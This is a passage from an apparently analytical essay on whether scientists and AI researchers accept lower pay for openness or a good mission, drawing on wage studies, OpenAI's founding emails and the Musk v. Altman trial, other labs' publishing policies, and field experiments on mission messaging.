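If the pay discount is real, estimates of how much openness helps research could also be too high. Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn found that drug firms with strong incentives to publish were about 40% more productive at research. Stern calculated that if salaries made up two-thirds of a firm's research spending, paying scientists 20% less would let it hire nearly 15% more of them on the same budget. Lower pay, rather than anything the firm learned through publishing, could therefore explain over a third of the productivity advantage.

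### Scientists who would stop publishing for nothing

Stern estimated an average, from which we can infer little about how many scientists care about publishing. Roach and Sauermann (2011), in *The Price of Silence*, surveyed about 1,400 junior life scientists. Each person gave the lowest salary they would accept for industry research jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. Someone who would accept $80,000 with publishing and $95,000 without it values publishing at $15,000.

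This survey method separates publishing from everything else about a job, and it covers people who would never receive an offer from a closed firm. Its weakness is that the answers are hypothetical. Respondents lose nothing by saying they would refuse to work in secret, and a graduate student may not know how they would react to a real offer.

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, extended the analysis to more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering, whose answers varied widely. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any salary. But over a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay, and some even seem to see publishing as a burden.

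People who care less about publishing are also more likely to want to work in industry. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. A company that assumes its applicants value publishing as much as the average academic does will overestimate how much it can save on pay by letting them publish. In a 2011 working paper based on the survey of life scientists, Sauermann and Roach argued that some open firms may even have to pay their scientists extra to publish.

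These findings are hard to reconcile with Stern's. Over 90% of the job offers he studied allowed publishing, so the firms that banned it needed only a small share of the available scientists. If a third of the people heading for industry didn't mind secrecy, those firms should have been able to fill their jobs from that group without paying a premium. Yet Stern's estimates imply that they offered the same person 15% to 30% more than firms that allowed publishing.

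Perhaps closed firms couldn't tell which applicants didn't care about publishing, or wanted particular scientists who did. Stern's biologists had also stayed in academic research longer than the PhD candidates, so they may have cared more about publishing. His ten or so closed jobs may also have been unusual, which is hard to rule out with so few.

Sauermann and Roach found that scientists who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money than other scientists to give up publishing. They also wanted higher pay when they could publish. For example, an average scientist might ask for $80,000 with permission to publish and $85,000 without it, while an excellent one might ask for $100,000 and $120,000. Letting the excellent scientist publish would save the firm $20,000, but that scientist would still be more expensive than the average one.

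A secretive firm can keep its wage bill down by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but it will probably get a weaker research staff. A firm competing for the best scientists has more to gain from openness. This is the most relevant finding for frontier labs, though it relies on PhD candidates' ratings of their own ability, which are a rough guide to who the best researchers will be.

### When publishing is an investment

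If scientists accept lower pay partly to improve their job prospects, an open employer's savings may not last.

Suppose a researcher gives up $20,000 a year for three years to work somewhere that allows publishing. The papers make the researcher better known, and a rival then offers a raise of $30,000 a year. If the employer matches the offer, within two years it has paid back the $60,000 it saved, and the researcher continues to earn more after that. If it doesn't, the researcher leaves for the rival. Over a whole career, this person may not have given up any money.

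Sauermann and Roach point out that a firm can pay less for longer if its scientists value openness itself. In their survey, scientists who mainly wanted papers to improve their job prospects needed a smaller pay premium to stop publishing than those who wanted to advance science. This makes sense, because a higher salary can make up for the future earnings they hoped papers would bring.

Stern tried to account for ambition by including promotion prospects inside the firm in his salary comparisons, but a published paper may be worth most to a scientist who leaves. The pay discount he found therefore probably reflects both a taste for science and an investment in future pay, in unknown proportions.

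### AI researchers

There is good evidence that papers lead to jobs for AI researchers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied people who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes its reviews and rejected papers as well as the accepted ones, so they could compare successful authors with similar authors who narrowly missed out.

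These decisions involve a lot of luck. A 2014 experiment at another leading conference found that a second set of judges would have rejected 60% of accepted papers. Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors whose referee scores, backgrounds and job histories resembled those of accepted authors. They then tracked who went to work for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft.

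Among authors who weren't already at one of these firms, an accepted paper raised the chance of working at one by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, men mainly moved to the big firms, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track university job, meaning one that can become permanent. The comparison could be misleading if recruiters noticed differences in quality that weren't reflected in the referee scores, but it is much more convincing than a simple count of papers.

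A young AI researcher thus has a financial reason to publish, even without any taste for science. But an employer that lets researchers publish may lose them to bigger firms. Among people working in industry outside the six big firms, those who published an AI paper were about twice as likely to move to one of the six the following year. For people already at the six, publishing was not clearly linked to whether they stayed in that group. These are correlations, but they suggest that small labs may lose more staff through openness than large ones do, because richer companies can use the small labs' papers to decide whom to hire.

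AI researchers who moved from universities to industry earned much more but published less. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau pay records up to 2021. It compared those who made this move with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years later, those who had gone to industry earned 63% more relative to those who had stayed in academia. They also published about 65% fewer papers a year, while their patents increased more than sixfold.

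Miserocchi and colleagues similarly found that five years after moving to one of the six big firms, researchers published 57% fewer papers than if they had followed the path of people entering tenure-track jobs. For AI papers, the fall was 46%. The fall in publishing may be overstated, because researchers published unusually many papers just before the big firms hired them.

University and industry jobs also differ in security, teaching, computing power and how much money the research can make, so the 63% gap doesn't measure how much researchers are paid to give up publishing. The same comparison for scientists in all fields gives a gap of only 23%. AI researchers seem unlikely to dislike secrecy nearly three times as much as other scientists, so companies probably wanted their skills more. Between 2001 and 2021, the earnings needed to be in the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from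 $595,000 to $1.94 million (in 2015 dollars), while in universities they rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

Isolating a publishing discount would also require data on what each employer allowed researchers to publish, which neither of these datasets contains. Permission can be partial. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a study of about 60,700 AI researchers, found that those in industry published fewer papers a year than academics but received about twice as many citations per paper. Companies may be publishing only their most impressive work, or only the work that doesn't help competitors.

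No study seems to have measured how much pay AI researchers give up to be able to publish. Stern's method would suit them well, since leading researchers often have several job offers. The main difficulty would be valuing equity. Stern recorded only whether an offer included stock options. That may have been enough for biologists earning $62,000, but it would miss much of the pay at a frontier lab.

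Stern's result is also hard to apply to AI because, as with any mission, the discount could be a share of pay or a fixed sum. On a package of $1.5 million, a 24% discount would be $360,000 a year, while the $15,000 discount from the late 1990s would be around $30,000 today, or 2% of the package. Stern found a discount whether he measured pay in percentages or in dollars, so we can't tell from his data which to use.

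Even a large discount might not persuade a lab to stay open once its work becomes valuable. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein (2008) used Stern's result to build a model of when research should move from universities to companies. Williams explains it in her lecture notes. A university lets scientists choose their approach and pays them R. A company can tell them what to work on, so it must pay:

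R + (1 − α)z

Here z is the extra pay a scientist would need to work on an approach they didn't choose, and 1 − α is the chance that the company will want them to do so. If z is $1 million and 1 − α is one half, the company pays a premium of $500,000.

Williams gives the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, the project is worth less than $10 million at the start, before subtracting anyone's pay, and $5 billion when the last stage begins. The $500,000 premium is a serious expense at first, but by the last stage it is trivial compared with the risk that the scientists will spend their time on something else.

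The model is about freedom to choose projects, but the same timing may apply to publishing, because a young lab with no product has much less to lose by sharing its methods than a lab whose methods already bring in billions of dollars.

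## How AI labs have used openness to recruit

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it had no product to protect and promised to share its research. Many of its founders' emails from that period are now public, and they show what OpenAI offered researchers, what rivals bid and why the founders thought openness would help them recruit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from OpenAI's blog posts and from a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, a co-founder and its main early funder. Each side had reason to release the emails that helped its case, so the collection is selective. But the founders were discussing real offers and had little reason to mislead each other about them.

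### What OpenAI offered its first researchers

Altman first pitched the idea to Musk in May 2015. He wanted a non-profit to hold the technology on behalf of the world, but also wanted the researchers to get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. By November Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was sending offers of $175,000 a year, plus a 0.25% stake in each batch of start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm Altman then ran.

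OpenAI's founders knew that rivals paid more. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and he wrote in his draft that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version left out the low pay and said the work was difficult. It also said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

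On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". He thought the team was motivated by the mission, but he wanted to raise their pay anyway to show that OpenAI would look after them. The next day OpenAI gave each of them another $100,000 a year and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. They had already agreed to join for $175,000, but because of the raise, nobody knows how many would have stayed at that salary.

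Brockman sent Musk a list of rival offers in February 2016. Together with later tax filings and court testimony, the list roughly indicates what five researchers could have earned elsewhere.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 at DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining | $275,000 plus start-up stock | Joined |
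| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million at Facebook, offered verbally | $275,000 plus start-up stock | Joined |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly stock | Over $800,000 in 2016, including a signing bonus | Joined, left after 11 months |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it stock | Standard offer of $175,000 plus a $125,000 target bonus | Stayed at Facebook |
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million at Google | Over $1.9 million in 2016, including a signing bonus | Joined |

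Schulman's OpenAI salary alone was higher than DeepMind's whole offer, so he gave up no pay. Zaremba seems to have given up a lot, but the amount depends on how the stock is valued. Brockman discounted it by 20% for each of the eight years before anyone could sell it, which made the founding team's 0.25% worth about $260,000 and Zaremba's package worth roughly $535,000, less than half of what Facebook had mentioned. Without this discount, the stock would have been worth about $1.6 million, and OpenAI's package would have been larger than Facebook's.

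Zaremba also told Wired in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value, which he suspected were partly meant to stop OpenAI from getting started. If so, the offers were higher than what he would have earned if OpenAI had not existed. Facebook's research group also published its work freely, so his choice is very weak evidence of how much he valued openness.

The pay of OpenAI's best-known recruits became public in a tax filing that OpenAI, as a non-profit, had to release. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, found that OpenAI spent a little over $7 million on pay and benefits for 52 people in 2016, and that more than a quarter went to Sutskever. Goodfellow got over $800,000 even though he only started in March. Brockman had planned to offer Goodfellow the same terms as the founding team, but asked Musk whether to go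 higher if Google competed for him. Musk answered that OpenAI should do whatever it took to get the best people. Goodfellow's first-year pay was higher than his annual pay at Google, though it included a one-time signing bonus.

Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers for "multiple times" what he accepted, and that others had too. In May 2026, he testified that he had declined $6 million a year at Google, about three times his OpenAI pay (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Brockman testified that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, until he said yes by text message just before OpenAI's launch, as Local News Matters reported. Since he wavered, he was probably close to indifferent between the two offers, so the gap of about $4 million a year may be a fair estimate of what everything else about OpenAI was worth to him, including the chance to found a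 lab, choose his colleagues and perhaps get rich later.

Researchers did turn down other offers to join OpenAI, and Sutskever and Zaremba probably gave up a lot of money by doing so. But measuring a mission discount requires comparing otherwise equal jobs, and neither Google nor Facebook had a job equivalent to a founding post at OpenAI. Pay also mattered to people who turned OpenAI down. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut, and he joined only in 2023. Brockman thought the lab had lost an undecided intern because it paid $9,000 a month when Google offered about $11,000. Two years later he told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

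### Was openness bait?

In January 2016, Sutskever told his OpenAI co-founders that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success. He was responding to an essay arguing that sharing AI research could make the world less safe, which someone had emailed to Musk and Musk had forwarded. Sutskever agreed that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied, "Yup."

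One reading of this exchange is that the founders used openness as bait. They advertised something researchers valued while privately expecting to withdraw it, and the launch announcement did not mention this. Other emails fit that reading. Before the launch, Brockman wrote that the messaging mainly had to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". In January 2018 he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and said that keeping it would require being seen as a place that provided a public good to researchers. In the same email he mentioned that OpenAI did not encourage people to write papers, although the launch announcement two years earlier had said it would encourage researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code.

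The other reading is that the mission was always to spread the benefits of AI, and that openness was one way to do that while it was safe. Altman's June 2015 plan already included an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and what to hold back. In November he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and referring to this rule in researchers' employment contracts. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation said it would seek to open-source technology "when applicable". When a Wired fact-checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman proposed to answer that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later.

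These readings are compatible. Sutskever gave safety as the reason to stop sharing eventually and recruitment as a reason to share in the meantime, and he could have meant both. The timing of the retreat from openness doesn't show which motive drove it, because a model that is dangerous to share is usually also valuable. There was a commercial motive as well. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, warned Musk in 2018 that a lab too small to compete with Google was helping Google "for free" by publishing, since Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers.

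There is strong evidence that the founders always planned to share less, but weaker evidence that they deceived recruits, because the emails barely cover what they told people in interviews. In his covering note for offer letters, Brockman promised that OpenAI would pay for trips to conferences where staff were presenting work, but he made no promise about publishing and mentioned a confidentiality agreement. Anyone who joined after April 2018 had fair warning, because that month OpenAI published a charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The 50 or so people who joined before mid-2017 had much less warning.

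### What the trial added

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. He said he had given money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. In January 2026 the judge found the evidence unclear but strong enough for a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, that April. OpenAI's lawyer told jurors there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Sutskever denied promising that OpenAI would stay a non-profit and said its mission was "larger than" its structure, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026).

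OpenAI also had to explain why it had removed the open-source aim from its certificate. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI said in its closing argument that open release would have sped up competitors' progress. This differs a little from Sutskever's reasoning in 2016, which was about unscrupulous people building unsafe AI. A lab could hold both views whether it thought its competitors were reckless or just wanted to stay ahead.

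At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a journal entry from August 2017, when the founders were debating whether to set up a for-profit company, in which he had written, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake was worth close to $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who had challenged Musk over safety in 2018, testified that he held more than $50 million. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer contrasted OpenAI with a university endowment, whose managers could earn more at a hedge fund but stay partly for the mission, and said OpenAI had reversed this arrangement.

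These fortunes don't prove that anyone joined for the money. Nobody could have counted on them in 2015, and the non-profit had no shares of its own to give. But researchers had some reason to expect a financial gain, since Altman had planned for one from the start.

On 18 May 2026, the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed his claims, CBS News reported in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors did not decide whether the founders had broken their promises, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Even a ruling on that question would have concerned promises to a donor, and the founders may have told researchers something different.

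### Hiring after OpenAI stopped sharing

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019. In its draft announcement, it listed the cost of computing power and the need to attract employees with "startup-like equity" among its reasons. The lab was also becoming more closed. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, and it released the model in stages over the following months. It never released the weights of GPT-3, and it left the model's size and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that year that the earlier policy of sharing had been wrong.

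OpenAI kept growing, from 52 people in 2016 to about 100 in March 2019 and roughly 4,000 in 2025. Brockman's 2018 plan called for 900 staff by the end of 2020, but the company still had fewer than 800 in late 2023. The plan depended on raising a lot of money, so the shortfall is poor evidence that secrecy put researchers off. We also can't tell from headcount whether the people who cared most about publishing stopped applying.

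Meanwhile, pay grew so much that by 2025 average stock pay alone was more than eight times the salary in the first offer letters. Research scientists at a well-established start-up can get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million, an investor told Fortune (2026). The non-profit's tax filings, which had been informative in 2016, became almost useless as a guide to what researchers earned. Fortune (2024) found that the non-profit had paid Sutskever only $322,201 in 2023, a sixth of his 2016 pay, but by then his wealth was in the for-profit arm.

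OpenAI also kept its mission of building AGI, which had nothing to do with publishing. The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* describes how early labs attracted researchers with that historic goal, which OpenAI turned into a "quasi-religious quest". Meta approached more than 100 OpenAI employees in 2025 and had hired at least 10 by late July, but most of them had not moved, even though OpenAI was by then one of the less open labs.

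Departures from OpenAI suggest that openness did little to keep researchers there. Several well-known researchers left in 2017, when the lab was still sharing most of its work. Goodfellow went back to Google, Karpathy went to Tesla, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel left with two colleagues to start a company. OpenAI lost many senior people again in 2024. Current and former staff gave several reasons, and The Information concluded that most of them came down to how gruelling it was to work there. Disputes about safety also played a part in some departures, but complaints about publishing were not prominent.

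Openness probably helped OpenAI's recruiting most when it had little else to offer. The new lab had no famous results, few chips and no valuable shares, but it could still give researchers public credit for their work. By the time it withdrew much of that credit, it could offer those other things instead. This explanation is more plausible than openness never having mattered, but OpenAI's record alone can't rule that out.

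### Labs that opened up and labs that closed

Apple's researchers, by contrast, published almost nothing until late 2016, and Bloomberg reported in 2015 that this secrecy was hurting the company's work on AI. In a list from February 2016, Brockman described Apple as "a bit desperate". It was offering $550,000 in cash, twice the salary of OpenAI's founding team, and he didn't think "anyone good" was accepting. The offer looks like the premium for secrecy that Stern's study of biologists would predict. But Brockman was a competitor guessing at other people's decisions, and Apple also lacked a strong AI research group for recruits to join.

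In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to lead AI research. That December he announced at a conference that Apple's researchers could publish, and its first paper came out the same month. John Giannandrea, who had run search and AI at Google, joined in 2018, and Goodfellow followed in 2019. The new policy may have helped Apple recruit them, though Giannandrea was an executive with little need to publish, and Apple could also offer a lot of money. Goodfellow left in 2022, reportedly because Apple wanted staff back in the office. His career shows why any one move is weak evidence of a preference for openness: he went from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, then to Apple and on to DeepMind, with no steady movement towards more open employers.

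Meta is a better example of openness attracting a particular person. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he agreed to set up Facebook's AI research group in 2013 only if it could do open research. The company was well behind Google at the time, but the group became one of the field's main publishers. Meta later also released the weights of its Llama language models. By 2025 the company was becoming less open. Zuckerberg had grown more cautious about releases, and The Information reported that the research group's papers faced extra review. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and in November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

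LeCun, Meta's most famous advocate of openness, may have left for reasons other than the company's retreat from it. He had argued for years that language models were a dead end, while Meta was spending billions on them under new managers. Many researchers had also left before him. The first Llama paper had 14 authors. Two of them co-founded the French lab Mistral in 2023, when Meta was near its most open, and only three of the 14 were still at Meta by the spring of 2025. Then, as its commitment to openness weakened, Meta hired dozens of leading researchers from its rivals by offering them extraordinary pay. If openness had been saving Meta money on pay, the company may have lost that saving in 2025, but it was also trying to catch up in a hurry and would probably have raised its offers anyway.

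Google DeepMind tightened its publishing rules with less upheaval. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and required more people to approve them. Researchers told the newspaper that the stricter reviews had contributed to some departures, and one former employee described being unable to publish as a career killer. This supports the view that many researchers want to publish partly to help them get their next job. However, the newspaper relied on unnamed staff and did not report how many people had left for this reason.

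Microsoft's AI division, which was not known for sharing its best methods, hired about two dozen DeepMind staff in the first half of 2025, so a desire for openness may not explain those moves. Some DeepMind staff in Britain also had contracts that stopped them from joining a competitor for up to a year, so any effect of the new publication rules could take a long time to appear. Comparing DeepMind teams whose papers were subject to the delay with teams whose papers were not would be a much better test, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

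Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has given perhaps the clearest explanation of how openness is supposed to help a lab recruit. He told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 in July 2024 that the company lost nothing important by publishing and open-sourcing its work, because a lead based on secrecy would not last. He said that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that giving things away makes a company more culturally attractive. DeepSeek followed this approach in January 2025, when it released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on the model's training.

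Liang's account fits the theory well, but it is an employer's opinion of his own staff. DeepSeek reportedly also paid very well, had thousands of chips thanks to the hedge fund that financed it, and gave young researchers unusual freedom to pursue their ideas. Liang said in the same interview that top people are drawn most to the hardest problems. Some researchers left anyway. Luo Fuli, who had worked on one of DeepSeek's best-known models, joined the electronics company Xiaomi, which also releases model weights.

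### New labs that recruit on openness

Thinking Machines Lab had the same opportunity to recruit through openness in 2025 that OpenAI had in 2015. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded the lab with a promise to publish often. It later released the weights of its main model, Inkling. Schulman became its chief scientist after a few months at Anthropic. When Meta tried to hire the lab's staff in July 2025, they turned down offers that reportedly started at around $200 million, according to Zafar's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1 Billion Offer To Poach Talent*.

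The mission discount here may be much smaller than it looks, because the staff also owned part of a company that investors had just valued at $12 billion, less than six months after it was founded. They may have expected their shares to be worth more than Meta's offer, and they may have wanted to keep working with Murati. Some of them also later left for labs that shared less of their work than Murati's did. Tulloch went to Meta within months. Barret Zoph, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with several colleagues, and Weng reportedly followed later that year.

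Reflection AI also uses openness to recruit. Two former DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it raised $2 billion in October 2025. Its early recruits, like those at Thinking Machines, can work in the open and also get shares that could become very valuable. OpenAI's first researchers got only small stakes in other people's start-ups, so their choices are better evidence of how much researchers value ideals than the choices of anyone joining an open lab today.

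## Whether people accept lower pay from employers they think do good

Studies of openness are a poor guide to what researchers would give up for safety, because scientists get credit for publishing, while a safety mission mostly benefits other people. Better evidence comes from studies of workers in other fields whose employers differ in how much good they seem to do. Some of these studies use a whole country's pay records, and others are experiments that changed what people knew about a job before they decided whether to take it.

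### Lower pay in greener sectors

The largest study, *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026), tests whether Swedes earn less in sectors with a good environmental reputation. It uses a 2021 online survey of 300 people, mostly young Europeans, who each rated 30 of 95 sectors on a scale from unsustainable to sustainable. The top fifth of sectors included education, social work, recycling and management consultancy, while oil extraction, plastics and coal mining came last.

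They then matched these ratings to official records covering Sweden's whole private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. The main analysis uses only men, because the Swedish army tested conscripts' reasoning and personality, and the scores measure ability unusually well. It includes about 17 million yearly observations. The results for women, whose ability had to be estimated from school grades, were similar.

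The basic equation is:

ln(wᵢₜ) = βGᵢₜ + controls + εᵢₜ

Here wᵢₜ is the pay of worker i in year t, and Gᵢₜ is 1 if that worker's sector is in the greenest fifth and 0 otherwise. The controls include occupation, ability scores, place of residence, schooling and experience, so the equation compares, for example, an accountant at a recycling firm with a similar accountant at a plastics factory. The estimate of β is −0.084, which means the greener job pays about 8% less. Earlier drafts of the paper reported a gap of about 10%.

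| Comparison | Pay gap |
|---|---|
| All workers | 8% |
| Occupations found in nearly every sector | 13% |
| Workers who never moved between the greenest sectors and the rest | 10% |
| The same person before and after such a move | 5% |
| The same person, around a mass layoff at their firm | 5% |
| Best-rated firm in an industry against the others | 4% |
| Best-rated firm against the others, following the same people | 1.6% |

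Following one person across jobs removes hidden differences in ability, which might explain why the pay gap is smaller among people who moved. Krueger and colleagues tested this by comparing the same movers with each other instead. The gap was again 5%, so hidden differences between movers seem to matter little. The gap may be smaller because people who move in and out of green sectors care less about the environment than people who spend their careers there. But people who never moved can't be followed from one sector to another, so the 10% gap among them could still reflect something other than concern for the environment.

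Another problem is that people who choose to leave a green employer may do so because they want more money, for example after having a child. Fewer moves are voluntary when a firm sheds at least 30% of its staff, and the pay gap among workers from such firms was still 5%.

### Other explanations for the Swedish gap

Green sectors might pay less because they are nicer places to work in other ways. The same raters also scored sectors on other qualities, and the greenest sectors tended to score well on those too. Of the people working in the greenest sectors, 81% were in sectors that also ranked in the top fifth for job security, compared with 12% of everyone else. For work-life balance, the figures were 72% and 11%.

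Krueger and colleagues controlled for all of these ratings, and the gap grew slightly, to 11%. When they instead used official records, such as dismissals, sick days and parental leave, it shrank to 6%. It is reassuring that a gap remained in both cases, but there are only 95 sectors to compare, however many workers they employ. With so few, it is hard to separate a sector's greenness from its other attractions when the two tend to occur together.

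The pay gap stayed between 7% and 10% from age 30 to age 55, which is evidence against the idea that people accept low pay early in exchange for a better career. People who had worked in a green sector at 30 still earned 1% to 3% less in later decades, wherever they worked by then. The gap did narrow for people who stayed with one employer, from about 10% at the start to about 4% after more than ten years, so faster raises make up for some of the lower pay but not all of it.

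Shorter hours don't explain the gap either. In a separate Swedish survey, 19% of full-time workers worked under 40 hours a week, and those in green sectors were about 4 percentage points less likely than others to do so. The survey has no data on ability, so this comparison is cruder than the ones for pay.

A harder objection is that some industries, such as oil and carmaking, pay everyone well for reasons unrelated to pollution. In the Swedish data, receptionists and executives both earned about 12% or 13% less in green sectors, as one would expect if dirty industries simply had more money or paid more generously.

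Comparing firms within an industry avoids this problem and produces the smallest gaps in the table. These comparisons mainly cover large listed companies and use a commercial rating that many employees have probably never seen, so they may understate how much workers care. Pay also rose slightly in years when a firm's reputation suffered. Swedes quite likely accept somewhat less pay from green employers, but the gap caused by greenness itself is probably closer to 2–5% than to 13%.

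### Telling applicants about a good cause

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments that varied what applicants read about the employer and kept everything else about the job the same.

In 2011 she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for small payments, and offered a one-minute job interpreting an image. Most of the workers, chosen at random, first read that the company gave money to charity, while the rest were not told this. Each worker stated the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents. The company picked a payment at random and gave the job to everyone who had asked for that amount or less.

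This procedure gives people a reason to state the lowest pay they would accept, because asking for more can lose them the job and can never raise their pay. Suppose someone would do the job for 12 cents but asks for 20. If the random payment is 25 cents, they get 25 cents either way. If it is 15 cents, they miss a job they would have taken at that pay.

The 342 workers who read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the 92 others asked for 15.8 cents. The difference of about 12% is only borderline significant. Almost all of it came from workers with perfect records, meaning those whose previous employers on the site had approved all of their work. Without the message, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium. This matters to employers who hope to attract the best people with a mission, but the comparison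 includes only about 23 workers with perfect records who didn't see the message.

For the second experiment, in 2013, Burbano worked with a real start-up hiring freelancers for data entry on the site Elance. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44% less than the $131 average for the others.

A few very high bids account for part of that gap. The median bid was 38% lower, and leaving out extreme bids reduced the average difference from $58 to around $30. There were only 79 bids, and the message also promised excellent service to customers, which might have impressed applicants for a different reason. The message probably lowered bids, but the 44% figure is too unreliable to apply to other workers.

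### Why a selfish worker might respond

Burbano found more evidence that people accept lower pay because they expect the employer to treat them well than that they do so because they enjoy working for a good cause. After the first experiment, she asked the workers who had read about the charity how they interpreted it. Those who took it as a sign that the employer would treat workers well had asked for about 4 cents less than those who didn't. When she controlled for this, workers who said the charity made them feel good had not asked for significantly less than the others.

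People hired through a website have to worry about whether the employer will pay them, and a company that gives to charity may seem less likely to cheat. Even a completely selfish worker could therefore accept lower pay from it. This evidence is only a correlation, because trusting people may interpret the message favorably and also ask for less money regardless of what it says.

The employer in that experiment was also fictitious. Workers asked for less pay for a one-minute job because of a few sentences they couldn't check, whereas a researcher who joins a lab has years to find out whether its claims were sincere.

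### Attracting better workers without cutting pay

An employer can also benefit from a good cause by hiring better people for the same pay. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a consulting firm to test this. In 2016 they advertised data-entry work in 12 American cities, and 1,103 people asked for details. Each person got a letter offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half of the letters included four extra sentences saying that some of the firm's clients were charities, such as those working on education for disadvantaged children, and that the firm charged these charities only what the work cost.

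| Hourly pay | Applied after the standard letter | Applied after the letter about charities |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30% | 38% |
| $15 | 41% | 49% |

The four sentences about charities raised applications by about 8 percentage points, or a quarter. An extra $4 an hour raised them by 11 points, so the sentences attracted about as many extra applicants as a raise of roughly $3 an hour would. Given the sample sizes, the true effect of the sentences could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points. The paper reports much narrower margins of error, which look like a mistake. Applying also takes very little effort, and nobody in the experiment had to give up any pay.

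The firm then hired 170 of the applicants to work from home for up to ten days, recording things like potholes and broken windows in street photographs. If those who had read about charities did better work, the letter might have attracted better workers, or the thought of helping a charity might have made the same workers try harder.

Hedblom and colleagues separated the cause's effect on workers' behaviour from differences in the kind of person each letter attracted. Everyone worked the same mixture of days, whichever letter had recruited them. On alternate days, workers' screens described the client as either a charity or an ordinary business. The researchers measured the cause's effect by comparing each person's charity days with their business days, then removed that effect before comparing people recruited with different letters.

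People recruited with the charity letter took 15% less time per photograph and were about 4% more accurate. On charity days, both groups of workers took 24% less time per photograph and spent 43% less time idle between photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy, but they didn't choose to work longer hours.

Because charity recruits worked faster at the same hourly wage, each page cost the firm 14% less, even though they processed slightly fewer pages per day. Combining the higher wage with the charity letter also benefited the firm more than the sum of their separate effects. The richest labs similarly offer both a mission and very high pay. A lab could gain a lot from its mission without paying lower salaries, so an outsider looking only for lower salaries would miss the benefit.

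The figures depend on a statistical model of 170 people doing clerical work for ten days. Workers may well get used to hearing about charities after a few months.

### Higher pay for work that seems wrong

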